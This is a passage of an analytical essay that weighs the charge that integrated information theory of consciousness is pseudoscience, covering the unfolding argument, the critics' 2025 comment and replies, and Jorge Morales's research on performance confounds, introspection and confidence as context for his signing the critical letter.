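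The difficulty of refuting IIT is less unusual than the critics imply. Nautilus's *Inside the big bet on consciousness* invoked the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that a single experiment can almost never refute a theory, because its supporters can always blame something else. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it reasonable to protect a theory's core for a time, as long as the core keeps generating testable predictions with explanatory power. By that standard, IIT needs predictions that come from its core and aren't shared by rival theories.

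Integrated information theory makes at least two testable predictions. One is that silent neurons that could still fire contribute to experience. The other, according to Albantakis, is that changing the connections within the conscious part of the brain should change experience even if neural activity stays the same. Both follow directly from the idea that experience depends on what neurons could do as well as on what they are doing. Researchers have already looked for effects of connectivity in people, and a test of the prediction about silent neurons is under way.

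In their purest form, though, these predictions seem to involve a change in experience that no report could reveal. Suppose a scientist disables some neurons that were silent and would have stayed silent. No other neuron receives a different signal, so the person gives the same report as before. If her report does change, some neural activity must have changed too, and a supporter of another theory can cite that activity to explain the change.

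### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig, Michael Herzog and others turned this kind of difficulty into a general argument against IIT. Their argument is the best case for calling the theory "untestable in principle". Doerig and Herzog are both contributing authors on the 2025 comment, which cites a later paper of theirs but does not explain the argument.

It starts from the fact that engineers can "unfold" a network with feedback into one without it. For example, six units in three layers of two can reproduce two ticks of the earlier pair, A and B, which copy each other. The first layer holds the starting state, the second copies it crosswise, and the third copies the second crosswise. The last layer ends up in the same state as the original pair after two ticks, but no signal returns to a unit that helped send it. IIT gives such a one-way network a Φ of zero.

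Suppose someone unfolds the network in a person's brain, producing a copy that behaves as she would for some limited time, including when it answers questions about what she sees. IIT implies that the person is conscious and the copy is not. But scientists learn about other people's consciousness from what they say and do, so no experiment that relies on reports could show that IIT is right about this difference.

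IIT's proponents knew about such copies before critics used them against the theory. Tononi and Koch wrote in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014) that a one-way network with a human brain's behavior would be a "perfect" zombie, meaning a system that acts like a conscious being but has no experience. They added that such a network would generally need many more units. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), Jake Hanson and Sara Walker described a one-way copy with exactly as many states as the original, so a supporter of IIT could not say that feedback at least made the system more efficient. They concluded in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) that nobody can directly test the theory's predictions. Hanson is also a contributing author of the 2025 comment.

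IIT's supporters accept the premise. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) has an example of three small systems that behave identically and pass through equivalent sequences of internal states. Φ is 21.01 for the first and 3.64 for the second, and the third is not a single system because it splits into two smaller ones. In IIT, consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does, so the theory's supporters deny that a computer would be conscious just because it simulated a conscious system.

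Proponents of IIT reply that the unfolding argument leaves out the one case of consciousness that each of us knows directly. Albantakis argues that a healthy adult's experience confirms her own reports, whereas the unfolded copy would have no experience to confirm its reports. On this view, scientists should build and test their theory on people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to less familiar systems. But the copy would also claim to have confirmed its reports. That claim would be false if IIT is right, which is the point in dispute.

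He and colleagues replied differently, by comparing a four-unit network with feedback, for which φ was 0.28 bits, with a one-way chain, for which φ was zero. At the chosen delay, any given input led to each output with the same probability in both networks, so no number of behavioral trials could tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four. They concluded that the unfolding argument shows the limits of behavioral evidence, and that scientists can tell the two kinds of network apart by measuring their internal activity.

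The recording is useful for showing which network has the higher φ, but it can't show whether that network is conscious, which the critics say nobody can test.

The unfolding argument therefore survives, but Klincewicz and colleagues are poorly placed to use it. They describe several rival theories as properly testable, including local recurrence theory, in which a person consciously sees something only when higher visual areas send signals back to early ones. They write that several experiments have confirmed this theory's predictions. But an unfolded copy would give all the same reports without any such feedback. If the argument makes IIT unscientific, it also threatens local recurrence theory, unless that theory's supporters say that only the computation matters and not the physical feedback. Experiments on ordinary brains should be good enough to test IIT if they are good enough to test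 local recurrence theory.

### Does the definition of pseudoscience fit?

The 2023 letter did not define pseudoscience. In the 2025 comment, Klincewicz and colleagues draw on dictionaries and the philosophical literature to define it as unscientific claims falsely presented as scientific. They give claims that are untestable in principle as an example of unscientific claims.

IIT's proponents present it as science. The wiki by Hendren and colleagues opens by describing the theory as an attempt at a scientific account of consciousness. Whether they present it falsely depends on whether its core claims are unscientific. The critics are right that no experiment so far has tested whether consciousness is integrated information. The changing formulas and the difficulty of computing Φ do not show that no experiment could. The unfolding argument comes closest to showing this, but only for someone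 willing to apply it to other theories too. The critics could more easily defend "untested at its core" than "untestable even in principle".

The critics also object that IIT's proponents make metaphysical claims about free will and about neurons not truly existing, and that the theory may conflict with current physics, a problem they say its proponents acknowledge. They object to the way IIT has been promoted too, though they concede that misrepresentation does not by itself make a theory unscientific. The metaphysical claims are probably the most damaging of these points, because it is hard to imagine an experiment that would bear on whether neurons truly exist. The letter had objected to calling IIT a leading theory, but one contributor, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, called it "a leading theory of consciousness" in *Moving consciousness science forward*, his summary of the comment for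 his institution.

Tononi, Koch and their colleagues replied in Nature Neuroscience that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", as Zimmer reported, and that the new comment was an attempt at "damage control" with "a philosophy-of-science veneer". The first remark is partly fair, given the letter's mistaken citation on fetuses, but the second is unfair because the comment separates the theory's core from the research around it and gives reasons that others can check.

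In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, published in the same journal, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and considered what the field could learn from the dispute. They noted that the scientific study of consciousness had become respectable only three decades earlier. They argued that consciousness researchers have a right to be wrong and "perhaps even the duty to be bold", a line that Scientific American quoted. Seth has also called the campaign against IIT an attempted "scientific excommunication". Their plea for boldness is reasonable in a young field, but it doesn't answer the critics directly, because a right to be wrong matters most for a theory that evidence could show to be wrong.

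Ruan and Li had already tried to separate the sound parts of IIT from the rest. In *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* (2024), they argued that part of the theory describes autonomous systems, or systems that have reached some critical level of complexity, and that its proponents then make a further claim about consciousness. They attributed much of the criticism to the gap between that description and the claim about consciousness, and thought that IIT's problems were far from serious enough to make it pseudoscience.

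In a second adversarial collaboration, ARC-INTREPID, researchers are testing IIT against two theories that explain perception through the brain's predictions about the world.

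## How does Morales think consciousness should be studied, and does that explain his signature?

Most of Morales's work is about how to measure consciousness in people. He told Zambrano in 2021 that he wanted an "objective" understanding of "subjective" phenomena such as awareness and metacognition (the capacity to judge one's own mental processes). He is not known to have said why he signed the letter, so his papers are the best guide to why he might have objected to IIT.

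### Equal performance, different awareness

Researchers looking for the neural basis of consciousness often show people faint pictures and compare their brain activity when they report seeing something with when they report seeing nothing. But when people see a picture, they are usually also better at saying what or where it was. Any difference may therefore come from stronger visual processing, which can also happen unconsciously. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015) argued in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* that researchers rarely remove this confound.

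One apparent remedy is to compare only trials with correct answers. Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim tried this in 2009. Their participants looked for a patch of more steeply tilted lines in one of four quadrants, named the quadrant, and said whether they had seen the patch or were guessing. Because a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, the team also corrected for lucky guesses.

Suppose someone reports guessing on 100 trials and is wrong on 60 of them. If every wrong answer is a pure guess, and pure guesses are wrong three times in four, then there were 80 pure guesses, and 20 of the 40 correct answers were lucky. Lamy's team assumed that the brain's response on lucky trials looked like its response on wrong ones, and subtracted it from the response on correct trials. Dehaene called the result "a perfect control".

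Morales and colleagues objected that this method treats visual processing as all or nothing. According to signal detection theory, which has much better support in vision research, a picture produces an internal signal that varies in strength and always contains noise. Answers given without awareness come from weak signals, whether they are right or wrong, and those given with awareness come from strong ones. Removing the lucky guesses barely changes this difference in signal strength. The team simulated 10,000 trials in which the brain's response had an early part that grew with signal strength and a late part that appeared only with awareness. A good correction should have left only the late part, but Lamy's also left much of the early part.

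Morales and his co-authors had a better mathematical correction, but it assumed that brain activity rises in proportion to the internal signal, which they could not confirm for real recordings, so they preferred to match performance in the experiment itself. Lau and Richard Passingham had already done this in 2006 by showing people a shape followed by a mask that made it hard to see. At two delays, people identified the shape equally well but differed by about 10% in how often they said they had seen it. Part of the prefrontal cortex was more active at the delay that produced more awareness. But the difference in awareness was small, and the method works only with a special kind of stimulus.

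In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes claims similar to Morales's that Lau and the philosopher Matthias Michel have made. If a strong signal is part of what makes a perception conscious, researchers who match performance across conditions could remove some of what they are trying to find.

The Cogitate experiment did not use this method, because it did not compare seen pictures with unseen ones. The critics denied that the Perturbational Complexity Index supports IIT on grounds much like Morales's, arguing that something other than consciousness might explain the difference.

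### How reliable is introspection?

In *Introspection Is Signal Detection* (2024), Morales applies the same theory to judgments about one's own experience. In his model, a toothache produces an internal signal that is usually stronger when the pain is more intense. The person judges that she is in pain if the signal exceeds a level called the criterion. Her judgment can be wrong because the signal is noisy.

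The signals can be pictured as two overlapping bell curves, one for signals with pain and one for signals without it, with the criterion midway between their peaks. If the peaks are one standard deviation apart, she will be right about 69% of the time. If they are three apart, as they might be for a severe pain, she will be right about 93% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since Morales uses the theory's concepts rather than its exact mathematics.

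The criterion can also move. Someone whose toothache has almost gone after a painkiller may judge that it has gone completely. Someone with the same faint pain who knows that painkillers take hours to work may accept weaker evidence and correctly judge that it is still there. With the peaks one standard deviation apart, moving the criterion down to the peak of the no-pain curve raises the share of pains detected from 69% to 84%, but it also raises the rate of false reports of pain from 31% to 50%. Morales uses the same idea to explain why a frightened patient under anesthetic may yelp before the dentist touches him.

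Many philosophers find it hard to believe that someone could be in pain without noticing it. Morales responds by citing patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who performed a visual task normally, but whose ability to judge their own accuracy fell by half. He concedes that this evidence is indirect, because judging one's accuracy is not quite the same as judging one's experience.

In this paper, Morales comes closest to disagreeing with IIT's starting point. Tononi begins with axioms about experience that he thinks nobody can doubt, whereas Morales assumes that introspection is an ordinary capacity that sometimes fails. Morales thinks people who call it infallible rely on easy examples, such as intense pain. But he directs this argument at Descartes and some recent philosophers, not at Tononi. His model covers particular judgments, such as whether a tooth hurts, and doesn't settle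 whether anyone can be certain that every experience is unified. He also says the model doesn't depend on any specific theory of consciousness.

### Confidence as a measure of consciousness

In *Confidence Tracks Consciousness* (2022), Morales and Lau usually prefer to ask people how sure they are of an answer instead of how clearly they saw a picture. Their main reason is that researchers can check whether a participant's confident answers are right more often than her hesitant ones, but nobody can check whether she really had a "brief glimpse" of the picture. Confidence also has a clear definition, the subjective probability of being correct, which stays the same from task to task. A label such as "brief glimpse" is vaguer, since one participant may use it for any flicker and another only for a recognizable feature.

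Newer work supports their caution about visibility scales. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025) reports that where people set their criterion distorted the measured brain effects, and that the most widely used visibility scale did not prevent this. But confidence ratings also depend on criteria, so switching to them might not solve the problem.

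The chapter replies to the philosopher David Rosenthal, who argued in *Consciousness and confidence* (2019) that confidence is not a reliable test of consciousness. One of his examples was peripheral vision, where a person may consciously see something without being confident about what it is. Morales and Lau answer that the person may still be quite confident that something is there, so researchers need to ask the right question. Rosenthal also cited a study that found different patterns of brain activity for confidence and awareness. Morales and Lau reply that the study had not matched performance.

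They also concede that a participant who knows that 70% of the pictures are of type A can close her eyes, answer "A" and be fairly confident. They therefore don't equate confidence with consciousness, and they recommend visibility reports where researchers can't rule out such outside knowledge.

Rosenthal also doubts that being conscious makes a mental state more useful. Morales and Lau point to GY, a patient with blindsight who could respond to things in part of his visual field while denying that he saw them. Experimenters adjusted the stimuli so that he did equally well on his blind and sighted sides. He could then bet on his answer or on a coin toss, and his bets followed his accuracy much more closely on the sighted side. This suggests that consciousness improves metacognition, although the evidence comes from a single patient.

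Morales returned to the subject after the letter, in "Confidence in Consciousness Science" (2025), a reply to the philosopher Maja Spener. In *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception*, Spener distinguishes introspection as a mental capacity from introspection as a method. In *Calibrating Introspection*, she defends a moderate skepticism, arguing that people can learn about their own minds by introspection, but within limits. Neither she nor Morales thinks scientists should discard introspection, but according to the abstract on PhilPeople, Morales argues that confidence ratings are a more promising way to connect subjective experience with objective measurement than she allows.

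### Does the front of the brain only report?

Supporters of IIT tend to explain prefrontal activity as a by-product of reporting. In *Minority reports*, Michel and Morales (2019) argue that this explanation fails. They accept that it could work for an early experiment by Dehaene and others, in which people named a word if they saw one and did nothing if they didn't. In most later experiments, people had to respond either way, so the effort of responding should cancel out, but the difference in prefrontal activity remained.

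A more careful version of the opposing argument is that a person who saw something has more to hold in memory. Michel and Morales answer with experiments where the subject only has to remember whether there was anything there. In one, by Victor de Lafuente and Ranulfo Romo, monkeys felt for a faint touch and pressed one of two buttons. In a control task, the correct button lit up before the touch, so the monkeys already knew which one to press. If the frontal neurons had been responding to the choice of button, they should have fired early, but their activity was almost the same as in the ordinary task. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the reporting explanation, though the touch might still prompt other kinds of thought.

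The evidence from experiments without reports is less favorable. In 2014, Stefan Frässle and others showed each eye a different image, which makes perception alternate between the two. They inferred the switches from pupil size and eye movements. They found activity in part of the prefrontal cortex when people reported the switches, but not when they didn't report them. Michel and Morales reply that such switches can occur even between images nobody sees, and that functional MRI may miss subtle activity. But if a scanner can miss the relevant activity, a scan that finds none can't count against prefrontal theories. Critics have complained about similar excuses from IIT's supporters.

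More recent recordings from inside the skull have not settled the matter. Block notes in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024) that researchers can decode a picture's high-level features from the prefrontal cortex, but not its low-level ones, and that they can do so only briefly, even when the person keeps seeing the picture. Both camps have claimed support from these results.

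### From his methods to the letter

Nothing in these papers suggests that Morales regarded IIT as pseudoscience before 2023. Michel and Morales treat it as one of several competing theories and use evidence to dispute its claim about the back of the brain. Morales and Lau (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, mention it without judgment and only in a list of approaches, as an example of explaining consciousness by "systemic properties (e.g. integrated information (Tononi 2008))".

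Another passage in that chapter comes closer to the letter's argument. Morales and Lau point out that, under local recurrence theory, a person could be conscious without knowing it and without any possible sign of it in her behavior or thinking. In a footnote, they refer readers to criticisms of the "scientific viability" of this idea, including one that Morales wrote with Ian Phillips. The grid that would be conscious under IIT is a more extreme case. It can't perform a task, describe an experience or rate its confidence, so none of Morales's methods would work on it. Someone with his views could easily agree with the letter that such claims are a problem.

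Morales's views on method don't imply that IIT is pseudoscience. His papers contain rules for designing good experiments on people, and a theory can break those rules, or lack the right experiments, and still be scientific. IIT's supporters could even adopt his method by matching performance, varying awareness, and seeing whether activity changes at the back or the front of the cortex. But that test, like the Cogitate experiment, would leave the theory's core untested.

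Morales's views on method may not explain his signature at all. Brian Odegaard, who wrote a chapter with Morales on performance confounds, also signed the letter, and his explanation was mainly about publicity, funding agencies and the definition of Φ. Morales may have had similar concerns. In their 2022 chapter, Morales and Lau gave a "socio-strategic" reason for studying confidence. They argued that it belongs to mainstream psychology, and that funding, jobs and standards of rigor depend partly on a researcher's peer group. But the chapter is weak evidence of Morales's own motives in 2023, because it is about confidence ratings and he wrote it with Lau, who later began drafting the letter.

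A less flattering explanation is that the signatories were backing rival theories, and Morales did have a stake in one. In 2020, he and Lau concluded that the evidence favored higher-order theory, in which a perception becomes conscious when a further process, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, represents or selects it. They based this partly on a comparison of three models using data from one experiment, and warned that the result might not generalize. PhilPeople also lists a 2018 paper on metacognition and the prefrontal cortex by Morales, Lau and Stephen Fleming. Lau and Fleming helped draft the letter, as did Megan Peters, whom Morales and Lau thank for comments on their 2022 chapter.

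But rivalry alone doesn't explain the pattern of criticism very well. In the same 2020 chapter, Morales and Lau argued that the evidence counted against local recurrence theory, which also places consciousness toward the back of the brain. Yet they both contributed to the 2025 comment, which describes that theory as properly testable. They were evidently willing to call a rival theory scientific while thinking it wrong. Their professional interests are a good reason to check the letter's claims carefully, as Tim Bayne did with the citation about fetuses, but don't show that any of them is false.
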